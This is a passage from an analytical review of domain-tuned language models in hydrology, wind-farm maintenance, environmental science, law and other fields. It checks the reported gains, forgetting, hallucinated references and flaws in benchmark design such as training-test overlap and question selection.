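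RL restored the persistence, and HydroAgent again used all its turns, ran 12 to 17 simulations per gauge and made no malformed calls. According to the paper, the team couldn't have started RL from the base model because that model made too many malformed tool calls in early pilots. But in the results table, the base model made one such error across the four gauges and the SFT model made 16. The early pilots may have used a different setup. Without a run that applies RL directly to the base model, it's impossible to say whether the SFT stage helped.

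The paper gives HydroAgent's mean score as 0.20 and its median as 0.50, but the scores in its table have a mean of 0.22 and a median of 0.53. Both of the paper's figures would be about right if the Georgia score were 0.61, which the appendix gives for that gauge in one place. If 0.61 is correct, tuning made the model slightly worse in Georgia, and the claim that it improved at every gauge is false. The New Jersey and Kansas scores also differ by 0.02 or 0.03 between the table and the captions. Errors this small could explain the 0.03 gain in Georgia, but not the far larger gains in New Jersey, Kansas and Wyoming.

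### Is a small tuned model the better path?

*HydroAgent* argues that tuning a small model with a simulator closes the gap to human experts faster than waiting for the next frontier release. The paper gives the numbers needed to check this only for Georgia, where new releases raised scores more than tuning did. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 added 0.08 and moving from Gemini 2.5-pro to 3.1-pro added 0.38, while tuning Qwen3-4B added at most 0.03. HydroAgent's score of 0.68 would rank fourth, behind Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3-flash.

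More surprisingly, the untuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.65, better than five of the nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4-pro. A general model with four billion weights is unlikely to contain more knowledge of hydrology than GPT-5.4-pro, so the Georgia ranking probably reflects persistence at least as much as expertise. That weakens the argument that frontier models need domain training to do this job.

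HydroAgent looks better when compared with its own base model. The fit in Kansas rose from unsatisfactory to satisfactory, and the fit in New Jersey improved by 0.55, though it remained unsatisfactory. An agency that can't send its data to an outside company would care about these gains. But Kansas was the only gauge where tuning lifted the fit above 0.50. In Wyoming the tuned model still did worse than predicting the mean flow every time, even though that gauge contributed more than any other to the rise in the average.

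The team suggests that the CREST simulator itself performs poorly in the Wyoming basin, where the river is heavily managed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 matched the human expert there using the same simulator. The basin is also 17 times the size of the largest one in the RL training set, and according to the model card for *HydroAgent*, its performance on basins above 3,000 km² is unverified.

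NSE also doesn't measure everything a flood forecaster needs. At the Georgia gauge, where the overall fit barely changed, the error in peak flood height grew by 163%. Peak error fell at the other three gauges, and the team reports better timing at all four. But the timing figures are hard to interpret because they include an improvement of more than 200%, and an error can't shrink by more than 100%.

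Lower cost may be the best argument for the small model. The paper says that HydroAgent costs a tenth as much to run as a frontier model, which is plausible for its size, but the section cited for this contains no cost figures. *Agentic AI in Hydrologic Modeling* (Li, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk on the same research, aims only for a specialised model that matches frontier models, a more modest goal than the paper's. The abstract also lists GPT-5.5 Pro, which the paper didn't test, so the set of frontier models to compare against was already changing.

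RL may cause less forgetting than SFT, but the model went through both and the team ran no general benchmark after training, so these trials can't show whether it did here. If the model got worse at algebra or lost general knowledge, that might not matter much to an office that only wants to calibrate CREST. It would matter more if forecasters also wanted to ask the model why it had changed a parameter, or to use it with another simulator, which the team hasn't tried.

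The public version may not be the model in the paper. Its model card lists GPT-4o as the teacher, while the paper lists GPT-5. The card also gives a much weaker penalty for drifting during RL, 0.05 instead of 0.2. The paper reports that lower values led to degenerate output by about step 40, but the public weights come from step 100.

In *Is it ready to apply Large Language Models to frontline hydro practice?*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented another hydrology trial, of a flood-forecasting agent, at the European Geosciences Union meeting. They were still testing the agent in one catchment and reported "promising consistency and robustness" but no scores. Their abstract doesn't mention domain tuning, so even good results might reveal little about its effects.

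### Planning repairs on a wind farm

Tuning helped more clearly in a study of wind-farm maintenance, though the task was much narrower. In *Domain-Specific Large Language Model for Maintenance Decision-Making on Wind Farms*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built LLM4M, a model that decides which repair team should visit which broken turbines, and in what order. Teams charge different prices for each type of fault and travel at different speeds. The best plan has the lowest total cost for repairs and travel.

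Fan and colleagues generated 10,000 random problems with three teams and five turbines, and used an exact mathematical method to find the cheapest plan for each. They then tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the problems and solutions, using SFT with LoRA. Training runs of this kind took between 40 and 150 minutes on two graphics processors. The test consisted of 1,000 new problems of the same size:

| Method | Usable plans | Average cost error of usable plans |
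| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM4M | 100% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 83.4% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 15.3% |

Tuning clearly worked here. LLM4M produced a valid plan every time, and its plans cost far less than those of any general model. The base model answered the same problems, so the two can be compared directly.

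The comparison with the large models is less fair. The prompts pressed every model to give its final plan directly, which kept the output short but left little room to work out costs. That may be why the large models did hardly better on cost than the untuned small one. LLM4M was trained on 10,000 solved problems, so it could learn to estimate a good plan directly. A general model would normally reason through the options or write a program to compare them, but the study tested neither. The four large models were also well behind the best available models by the time the paper came out.

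A program could easily find the cheapest plan by checking them all. Five turbines can be ordered in 120 ways, and each order can be split among three teams in six ways that give every team work, which makes 720 plans. A computer can calculate the cost of all of them in a fraction of a second. Fan and colleagues also tried ant colony optimisation, a standard search method that gradually favours routes that were cheap in earlier attempts. Its average error was 1.4%, lower than LLM4M's. They reasonably argue that a text prompt is more convenient for maintenance staff who know no optimisation, but a general model that calls an optimiser would be just as convenient.

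LLM4M's advantage also depended on the problems staying the same. In one test, the teams started at turbines around the wind farm instead of at the depot, as they might if a new fault came in during the day. The model still produced usable plans 97.9% of the time, but its cost error rose from 2.0% to 15.1%, about the same as the untuned model's error on the original problems. Retraining on problems with scattered starting points reduced the error to 7.9%.

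Changing the size of the problem hurt performance more. Fan and colleagues trained 14 versions of the model, each on a fixed number of teams and turbines, and tested them all on a mixed set with two to ten teams and three to 20 turbines. The version trained on three teams and ten turbines did best, producing usable plans for 37.15% of the problems. The one trained on two teams and 12 turbines did so for only 1.55%. The original version, which had been reliable on its own kind of problem, produced usable plans for 34.10%.

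The abstract nevertheless calls the model's generalisation remarkable, and says that its plans cost only about 5% more than the best ones when it gets the plan right. That condition excludes most of the test problems. The ones the model solved are probably easier, so the 5% figure is likely to make it look better than it is. Some plans cost less than the supposed optimum because they left a team idle, which the exact method didn't allow and the prompt didn't forbid.

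Cost errors did vary with the number of teams used in training. The five versions trained with two teams had average errors of 14% to 19% on their usable plans, while the nine trained with three or more had errors of 3% to 7%. Fan and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour at a threshold. The difference could also mean that two-team problems give a model too little practice at choosing between teams. They didn't try training on a mixture of sizes, the most obvious remedy for a real wind farm where the number of faults changes daily.

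The mixed test did not include the untuned model or the large general models, so it can't show whether narrow training damaged the model's ability to plan at other sizes or whether the base model planned just as badly at those sizes. Fan and colleagues say that LoRA effectively prevents forgetting, but they didn't run a general benchmark either, and three of the models in *WaterGPT* scored lower on C-Eval after the same kind of training.

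## Specialised and general models compared in other technical fields

In hydrology, domain tuning raised exam scores by about 16 points, and WaterGPT lost eight points on a general benchmark. Results in other fields vary more. Some tuned models comfortably beat their base models, some scored below general models of the same size, and one family did worse than its base in the field it was tuned for.

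### Environmental science and research papers

The result most like hydrology's comes from environmental science, which covers water along with climate, soil and ecology. TranSpread's *EnvGPT* (2025), the announcement of a journal article, describes a model from the Southern University of Science and Technology and Tsinghua University. The team collected articles from open-access environmental journals, used GPT-4 to turn them into 112,946 instructions with answers, and used LoRA to tune a model of about eight billion weights on them. EnvGPT scored 92.06% on EnviroExam, a test of 936 questions based on university courses, about eight points above the baseline models.

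A gap of eight points on 936 questions is too large to be chance. Tuning roughly halved the share of wrong answers, from about 16% to 8%, as it did for WaterGPT and Hammer. The announcement doesn't name the base model, but it was probably Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that EnvGPT outscored.

EnvGPT also matched Qwen2.5-72B, a model about nine times its size, on the EnvBench benchmark. This is weaker evidence because the same team wrote both EnvBench and the training data and organised them around the same five themes. The announcement gives no score on a general benchmark.

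A tuned model can score higher than its base model because it has learned about the field or because it has learned how to do the test. In *LitBench*, Varvarigos, Bui and colleagues (2026) partly separated these two effects. Their software gathers research papers on a chosen topic and turns them into exercises, such as predicting whether one paper cites another or recommending a paper to cite. They tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights, on papers from a single field, and another on the same amount of material from unrelated fields, with the same settings.

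| Accuracy (%) | Base model | Tuned on random papers | Tuned on one field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting citations, biology | 16.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| Predicting citations, quantum physics | 22.3 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| Predicting citations, robotics | 16.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Recommending papers, biology | 4.4 | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Recommending papers, quantum physics | 1.6 | 44.4 | 52.0 |
| Recommending papers, robotics | 2.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

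The specialised model did better every time, so the choice of field matters, but it accounts for only 8% to 17% of the total improvement. Most of the improvement came from tuning on random papers. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made all of it look like an effect of domain tuning. This problem probably affects WaterGPT less, because its base model could already answer multiple-choice questions.

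The citation prediction results may also be weaker evidence than they appear. If the task is a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, guessing would score 50%, and only the robotics model clearly beat that. The base model's scores of 16% to 22% would then mostly reflect unusable answers. The recommendation results are more convincing. On writing tasks such as composing a title or an abstract, the specialised and random versions differed by less than 0.02 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and the random version was slightly ahead on one measure.

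In tests by Varvarigos and colleagues, a tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters beat GPT-4o at recommending papers in all three fields, but was worse than GPT-4o at predicting citations in robotics and quantum physics. In those two fields, DeepSeek-R1 recommended papers much better than either model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are both old models now. Tuning made the Llama model slightly worse at writing titles in the same two fields. Varvarigos and colleagues didn't run a general benchmark, so their results don't show what other abilities the models lost.

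### Seed science and astronomy

In seed science, specialised models did badly. Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SeedBench*, tested 26 models on 2,264 questions about plant breeding, using rice as the main example. Experts picked 279 passages, mostly from research papers, GPT-4 wrote questions about them, and specialists threw out about a fifth. Three of the models had domain tuning in agriculture or plant science. Ying and colleagues compare them with Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, which both scored about 54, but those models are larger. Some smaller ones make a fairer comparison:

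| Model | SeedBench score |
| --- | --- |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 53.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.45 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 41.59 |
| Aksara-v1-7B (tuned) | 35.04 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.44 |
| InternLM2-7B | 28.71 |
| PLLaMa-13B (tuned) | 17.57 |
| PLLaMa-7B (tuned) | 16.46 |

Ying and colleagues suspect that tuning damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions. When a prompt contained a worked example, the PLLaMa models often tried to answer the example instead of the question after it. The study didn't test the base versions of any of the three models, so the damage from tuning remains a hypothesis.

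The tuned models may also have started from older, weaker bases. The PLLaMa paper dates from January 2024, so the model's base can't be newer than Llama 2, and Aksara's was probably an early Mistral model. Age makes a big difference on this test, where InternLM2.5-7B scored almost 25 points higher than InternLM2-7B, the previous version at the same size. That difference is larger than any gap between Aksara and the general models of its size.

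An old base model could easily account for Aksara's score. It seems less likely to explain PLLaMa's, because Qwen2-0.5B, a general model with half a billion weights, scored nearly twice as high as PLLaMa-13B. Seven of the 11 task types also need little knowledge of seeds, because the prompt includes the relevant passage and the model has to summarise it, classify it or answer questions about it. PLLaMa-13B averaged at most about 28 on these seven. Tuning may be why it failed to use the text it was given, or the team may have started from a raw model that had never learned to follow prompts. Running Llama 2 on the same questions would help to show which.

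The scoring may exaggerate the problem. On six of the task types, SeedBench scores an answer by the words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer, which penalises long answers. QwQ-32B, a general model that writes out its reasoning, scored 33.55, lower than Aksara. The form of the prompt can also favour some models over others, as it has in tests of medical models.

Astronomers have compared a domain-tuned model with its base. *AstroLLaMA-Chat* (2024) describes a version of Llama-2-7B trained on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers. Its abstract reports "notable improvements in specialized topic comprehension", but also says that quantitative benchmarking was still in progress. Eight months later, Pan, Arora and Ting (2024), in *AstroMLab 2*, tested the AstroLLaMA series on multiple-choice astronomy questions and found that it scored below its base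 model. Domain training itself lowered the score, so the age of the base model can't explain the result.

Better training text, such as summaries of papers, recovered part of the loss. Continued pretraining could improve a model with 70 billion weights. Pan and colleagues attribute the smaller models' trouble to forgetting. A multiple-choice astronomy exam requires a model to read a question, compare the options and pick one. If training on papers weakens those skills, the model can lose more marks than it gains from its new knowledge.

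Small models can succeed in astronomy too. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes AstroSage, an eight-billion-weight model that, according to the paper's title, performs at the level of GPT-4o. The team started from Llama-3.1-8B, which already recalled more astronomy than the specialised models of its size. They also kept the review articles behind the benchmark's questions out of the training text, so AstroSage couldn't do well just by memorising them. AstroSage and AstroLLaMA are nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain why only AstroSage succeeded. The base model and the training data both changed, and either could be the reason.

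### Gains and losses in the same model

*SeedBench* and *LitBench* measure performance only within a field. Three other projects also tested general ability before and after training.

The oldest is Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues' *Juru* (2024), a model for Brazilian law. They continued pretraining Sabiá-2 Small, a Portuguese model, on 1.9 billion tokens of legal text, mostly academic papers, with no general text mixed in. They trained for nearly three passes through the data. Accuracy on law exams rose from 65.2% to a peak of 72.0% after 3.78 billion tokens, about two passes. Accuracy on general exams was highest before this legal training began, at 68.8%.

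The gain in law comes from very few questions. On the 160 questions from the bar exam, the score rose from 60.0% to 62.5%, which is four more right answers. On a national exam for law students, it rose from 70.4% to 81.5%. Those percentages fit 19 and 22 right answers out of 27, although the paper lists 35 questions. The reported rise of 6.8 points is the average of the rises on the two exams, which gives the three extra answers on the smaller exam more weight than the four on the bar exam. Pooling the questions gives a rise of about 3.7 points. The team also picked the version with the highest law score, and they acknowledge that the exams were already public when they collected the training text.

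The loss of general knowledge is better supported. After the model was trained on law, its accuracy fell in 48 of the 53 subjects of a national university exam, by as much as 14 points in speech therapy. If training had no effect, accuracy would have risen in about as many subjects as it fell. Accuracy in medicine rose by 13 points for no obvious reason. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found no clear link between the type of subject and the size of its loss, so a user could not have predicted that speech therapy would be the worst affected.

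In contrast, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) found almost no loss of general ability in one of their models in *Industrial-Instruction*. They collected 906 public documents on Panasonic products and had language models write multiple-choice questions about them, in which more than one option could be right. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote one set of questions for about $3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another for about $330. The team then trained all the weights of a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each set. They tested each copy on 1,000 questions held back from its own set, with passages from the documents in the prompt, and on all 14,042 questions of MMLU.

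| Training data | Panasonic questions before | After | MMLU before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by Qwen | 28.5 | 42.0 | 72.13 | 70.87 |
| Written by Claude | 40.9 | 56.4 | 72.13 | 72.08 |

Both models gained about as much as the hydrology models but lost much less on the general test. The one trained on Qwen's questions answered 177 fewer MMLU questions correctly, and the one trained on Claude's answered seven fewer correctly. More answers probably changed than these net losses show. If they changed as often as in Cho and colleagues' medical experiment, about 500 went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right.

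Surprisingly, the copy trained on the Claude set forgot less, even though that set was twice as large and so involved more training. Under Li and colleagues' explanation of forgetting, training a Qwen model to imitate Qwen's answers should also disturb it less than training it to imitate Claude's. The quality of the data may have mattered more. Filters rejected 43% of Qwen's questions for faulty format, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and Qwen's remaining questions may have contained more wrong answers. The team trained each model only once, so another run might narrow the gap. The loss was concentrated in the humanities, where scores in subjects related to moral reasoning fell by roughly ten points.

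MMLU may understate the damage in both cases because the training data was also multiple choice, so training continued to reinforce the skill of picking an option. The team didn't test free-form writing or instruction following.

Bakhtiari and colleagues also tried LoRA with four different inner dimensions, and the Panasonic score stayed between 28.2% and 28.7%. Their conclusion that LoRA can't affect a model's knowledge is too strong, since LoRA raised hydrology scores by 6 to 11 points in *WaterGPT*. More likely, the learning rate or another setting kept the added matrices from changing much.

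The last of the three projects concerns hydrogen energy. *Knowledge-extractor* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B that the team tuned with LoRA on 4,000 expert-checked questions and answers. Tuning raised the model's score on HydroBench, the team's own 648-question test, from 75.71 to 84.38. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.13, but the tuned model's leads over them are too small to mean much. The paper calls the training data "the curated HydroBench instruction dataset", so the training and test questions probably came from the same source and may overlap.

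The general scores moved in both directions:

- Mathematics and science fell from 64.28 to 50.00.
- Code fell from 28.57 to 23.81.
- English rose from 71.15 to 73.89.
- Chinese rose from 73.88 to 78.36.

The paper also reports a rise in general question answering, but those two scores are identical to the HydroBench scores, so this looks like the domain gain listed twice. It wrongly describes the five-point fall in code as the largest, although mathematics and science fell by 14 points.

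Both drops may come from a few questions. The code scores are consistent with six and five correct answers out of 21, so the loss could be a single question. The mathematics and science scores almost exactly match nine and seven correct answers out of 14. The team drew the questions in this category from the MATH benchmark and MMLU, and found the tuned model weakest on the hardest mathematics problems. That weakness is plausible after training on short factual answers, but confirming it would require a larger test. The team calls the trade-off acceptable because it wanted a specialist model.

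### False statements and invented references

Multiple-choice exams don't show how often a model makes things up when it writes freely. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 models, including seven tuned on scientific papers, which they compared with their base models. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, from engineering to philosophy, then listed references for it. A program split the paragraphs into separate claims and checked them against a survey article on the subject and, for some models, against web pages. Another program looked up the references in a large index of publications.

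| Base → tuned model | Claims supported by the survey | Score for real references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
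| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |

Support for the claims fell by two to seven points out of a hundred in five pairs and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. An unsupported claim may still be true, because a survey article can't cover everything about its subject. When the program checked claims against the web instead, OpenScholar scored higher than its base (0.629 versus 0.604).

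Two annotators in each field judged a sample of 958 claims, and their judgements agreed only modestly with these checks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 for the web check and 0.05 for the survey check. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.30. This makes it hard to say whether a fall of a few points in the survey score means more errors. The differences between tuned and general models as groups were also small, at 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations for the two measures of support.

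The finding about references is firmer, because all seven tuned models did worse than their base models and the automatic check agreed with a person on 90% of 115 references. A model trained on papers apparently learns what a reference looks like but not which papers exist. A hydrologist who asks a specialised model for sources should therefore look each one up, though the general models also gave many references that don't exist.

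Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that scientific models sound more certain but are less certain internally, judging by the probabilities they give to their own words. The four smaller tuned models were less certain by this measure, but the three larger ones, with 14, 32 and 70 billion weights, gave their words higher probabilities than their bases did. The claim about internal certainty therefore fits the average better than it fits the larger models, which an organisation with good hardware might choose.

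A narrower experiment suggests why errors persist after tuning. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions similar to the training data. The same model recalled nothing about newly introduced things with uncommon names, and scored zero on questions that required reasoning with the new information. A domain benchmark that resembles the training set would have missed both failures.

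### Why expert work needs general skills

A team that wants a specialist model may not care if it forgets moral philosophy, but the model still needs arithmetic and reasoning, because experts use them all the time. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* with an example from Chinese law. Interest on a private loan may not exceed four times a published market rate. If that rate is 3.6%, the limit is 14.4%, so a loan at 10% is legal. To advise a borrower, a model has to recall the rule, calculate the limit and compare the loan's rate with it. After training on legal questions and answers, it may recite the relevant article without doing the calculation.

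Liu and colleagues tuned a chat model on questions about Chinese laws, then tested it on tasks that required the same laws together with a general skill. One task was to choose the correct one of two options and explain the choice. Ordinary LoRA tuning lowered accuracy on this task from 88.44% to 68.34%, even though the task was in the field the model had been tuned for. Guessing would score 50%, so the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from about 77% to 37%. The tuned model also failed to give a complete explanation in about 15% of cases, whereas the base model always gave one.

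The gains on their calculation task are weak evidence of the opposite. The two scores rose from 6.91 to 19.67 and from 15.75 to 29.80, but both measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can rise because the model has learned to write in legal language. An answer that cites the right article but gets the amount wrong could still score well. Marking the final figures would show whether the arithmetic had improved.

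*HydroAgent* reports the same problem: SFT left its model unable to persist with a long calibration. The hydrogen team avoided it by running their demonstration program, which plans research, searches for papers and policies, and writes a report, on GPT-4 because it was better at planning than their own tuned model. They suggest combining a specialist model for knowledge with a general model for reasoning. Environmental work may need this combination more than most fields. According to *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context*, environmental problems involve many kinds of data that vary over space and time, and general models also struggle with them.

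There are good replies to this argument. Much technical work is closer to looking things up than to reasoning, and a model like Bakhtiari and colleagues' may work well for a technician who needs the right sensor for a machine. Their results also show that a model can improve greatly in its domain without losing much on MMLU. TranSpread reports, without giving scores, that EnvGPT did well on complex interdisciplinary questions. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* that medical tuning left most of a model's internal activity unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to wipe out general skills.

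Testing whether a tuned model can do a job therefore requires tasks that combine the field with the general skills the job uses, and few of these projects ran such a test. The table below gives changes in points relative to the base model, with WaterGPT for comparison.

| Field and model | Base model | Domain change | General change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrology, WaterGPT | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | +16.9 | −8.3 (C-Eval) |
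| Environmental science, EnvGPT | Probably Llama-3.1-8B | About +8 | None reported |
| Citation tasks in three fields | Llama-3.2-1B | +28 to +54, of which +2 to +9 from the choice of field | Not measured |
| Seed science, Aksara and PLLaMa | Not tested | Not measured | Not measured |
| Astronomy, AstroLLaMA | Llama-2-7B | Negative | None reported |
| Brazilian law, Juru | Sabiá-2 Small | +6.8, or about +3.7 with all questions pooled | Lower in 48 of 53 subjects |
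| Panasonic products, Qwen's data | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +13.5 | −1.3 (MMLU) |
| Panasonic products, Claude's data | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +15.5 | −0.05 (MMLU) |
| Hydrogen energy | Qwen3-8B | +8.7 | −14.3 mathematics and science, −4.8 code, +2.7 English, +4.5 Chinese |
| Science writing, seven models | Seven general models | −6.6 to +0.5 for supported claims, −14.2 to −3.8 for references | Not measured |
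| Chinese law | A general chat model | −20.1 on legal reasoning | Not measured separately |

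## How the choice of benchmark changes the verdict

All of these gains and losses depend on the tests used to measure them. A team building a test decides where the questions come from, which ones to keep, what skills they test, how to mark the answers and how to word the prompt, and any of these choices can turn a gain into a loss, or the reverse.

### Questions from the training sources

WaterGPT's team built its hydrology benchmark, EvalWater, with four hydrology experts and with GPT-4-turbo as an assistant. Because the test and the training data drew on the same kinds of source, the model may have met some of the questions before. *WaterGPT* gives no count, but the effect of any given overlap is easy to work out. Suppose the tuned model correctly answers every question it has already seen, and the base model found those questions no easier than the rest. If *s* is the share of the test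 that the model has seen, then

score on unseen questions = (83.09 − 100*s*) / (1 − *s*)

Subtracting the base model's 66.18 gives the gain on unseen questions:

| Share of the test seen in training | Gain on unseen questions, in points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.9 |
| 10% | 15.0 |
| 20% | 12.7 |
| 30% | 9.7 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 0.0 |

Memorisation could explain the whole gain only if half the test questions also appeared in the training data, which seems very unlikely. But an overlap of one question in five would remove a quarter of the gain, and is quite possible when both sets draw on exams from the web.

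A team can find exact copies by searching for them. It's harder to deal with questions that share only a source with the training text, as happened with HydroLLM-Benchmark, the set of textbook and article questions from *Toward HydroLLM*. Its four researchers first tested GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on the questions. Later in 2025, three of them used the benchmark to train the embedding models in *Domain-specific embedding models for hydrology and environmental sciences* (Sajja, Sermet and Demir, 2025). Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find the passages most relevant to a question.

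Sajja and colleagues held back 400 textbook questions for the test. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the exact questions, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on material unlike a textbook, such as an inspection log or a consultant's report. The same applies to the language models that Kizilkaya and colleagues tuned on similar material.

A simulator can generate questions that no model has seen. *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context* suggests using programs such as EPANET, which calculates flow and pressure in water pipe networks. Changing the pipe sizes or water demand produces a new problem, and the program calculates the answer. This would test calculation well, but a simulator can't generate questions about dam law or inspection rules, which is the knowledge many agencies want to add.

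### Choosing questions by who got them right

The easy and hard sets that WaterGPT's team used to track forgetting and learning tend to exaggerate both. The team tuned Qwen-7B, InternLM2-7B and ChatGLM3-6B after using the same models to select the questions. The easy set has 1,149 questions that all three, along with ChatGPT and GPT-4, answered correctly, and the hard set has 1,794 questions that all three got wrong. Any chance change in whether a tuned model answers correctly therefore counts as forgetting on the easy set or learning on the hard set.

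A model that picks one of four options at random will get about a quarter of the questions right. If those questions are put in an easy set and the rest in a hard set, the model has scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second. If it then answers every question at random again, it will score about 25% on each set. The model has not changed and its overall score is about the same, but it appears to have lost 75 points on the easy questions and gained 25 on the hard ones.

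Real models answer some questions reliably, so the effect on them is smaller. Qwen-7B scored 62.05% on EvalWater before tuning. If each of its answers was either reliably correct or a random guess, 49.4% were reliably correct and another 12.7% were correct guesses, so about a fifth of its correct answers were luck. If it guessed again, its score would fall from 100% to about 85% on the questions it had got right and rise from 0% to 25% on those it had got wrong.

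Even these figures probably overstate the effect. Five models rarely all guess the same answer correctly, so the easy set should contain few lucky guesses. Wrong answers also aren't always random, since a model may choose the same wrong option every time. An untrained model that always gives its most probable answer would give the same answers again. But any training, even on an unrelated subject such as cookery, shifts the probabilities and, when two options are close, can change the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

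The hard set is also larger than expected. Based on their EvalWater scores, if the three models had made their errors independently, there would be about 680 of the 10,202 questions that all three missed. In fact, all three missed 1,794. Many of these are presumably difficult for any small model, but some may have a wrong official answer, and a model can only improve its score on those by learning the same mistake.

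A team can avoid most of this by using one group of models to choose the questions and a different group for the test. It can also tune a second copy of the base model on unrelated text, as in LitBench, and subtract that copy's changes.

### Facts, applications and calculations

Hu and colleagues relied on experts rather than models' answers to decide which questions to keep in Hydro-SE Bench, released in December 2025. Their sources were 985 books, 600 industry standards, 57 laws and regulations, and 1,113 statistical yearbooks and bulletins. They collected 1,592 questions from textbook exercises and experts, then had language models write more from passages in the sources, using some of the collected questions as examples. At least three experts checked each question. The final set has 4,000 questions, 2,700 with one right option and 1,300 with several.

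The questions cover nine subfields and three kinds of skill. Basic questions ask for a fact or a concept, such as the name of China's largest freshwater lake. Application questions describe an engineering situation, such as choosing a type of levee that can withstand a 50-year flood and let fish spawn.

The third kind requires reasoning and calculation. One question gives a river basin of 2,916 km² and a six-hour unit hydrograph, a curve of the river flow produced by a standard amount of runoff. The flows on the curve add up to 11,475 cubic metres per second, and the model has to find the depth of runoff. Each flow lasts six hours, or 21,600 seconds, so the total volume is 11,475 × 21,600, or about 248 million cubic metres. Spread over the basin, this volume is 85 mm deep. One of the wrong options is 10 mm, a common textbook depth for a unit hydrograph, so a model that relies on the convention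 instead of calculating could easily choose it.

The gap between the small open models and the large commercial ones depends heavily on the kind of question:

| Average accuracy | Six small models | Ten large models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic concepts | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Engineering applications | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning and calculation | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The large models' lead was widest in calculation and, among the subfields, narrowest in industry standards, at nine points. The mix of questions can therefore make a small tuned model look much better or worse, enough to change whether a team would recommend it over a commercial one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.59 on standards, where the large models averaged 0.70, and 0.44 on calculation, where they averaged 0.78. If tuning raised both scores by 16 points, about as much as WaterGPT and Hammer gained overall, the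 small model would be five points ahead of the large ones on standards and about 19 points behind on calculation.

Tuning on laws and standards probably helps a model more with questions about standards than with calculation, so a benchmark with many questions about codified rules is especially favourable to domain tuning.

The general models, which newer ones have since overtaken, also rank differently on different parts of the test. Grok-4 came sixth overall but second in calculation. Kimi K2 did best on standards, at 0.78, while Zhipu's GLM-4.5 scored 0.64, 0.05 below Zhipu's smaller GLM-4-32B. Some of this is chance, because a subfield has only about 440 questions on average. Four of the top five models are Chinese, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a test in Chinese may have helped these models.

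For Hydro-SE Bench, Hu and colleagues let each model write out its reasoning, then used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to find the chosen letters in the response. Models therefore don't lose marks for ignoring the requested format, which is reasonable for a test of hydrology knowledge. But domain tuning can damage a model's ability to follow a format, as may have happened to the plant-science models in SeedBench. Such a model would get full marks on Hydro-SE Bench for a correct answer that another program couldn't read.

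Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model can judge its own answers. When Hu and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, GLM-4-32B chose 5 on 81.4% of the questions, and 74.4% of those answers were right. Only 34.8% of the answers it rated 4 were right. An engineer who checked only the answers rated 3 or below would miss most of the errors. None of the hydrology teams reported whether tuning made models better or worse at judging their own answers.

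No multiple-choice test closely resembles an engineer's work. Hu and colleagues list live data, images and open-ended decisions among the things their benchmark lacks. Medical researchers face the same problem. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviews 39 clinical benchmarks and sorts them into tests of knowledge, tests of practice and hybrids. MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, tests knowledge, while MedDialog, a collection of online consultations, tests practice. But tests that are closer to the job are not always more reliable. Medical experts validated MedQA, whereas MedDialog had only basic data cleaning and no clinical validation.

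### Marking open answers

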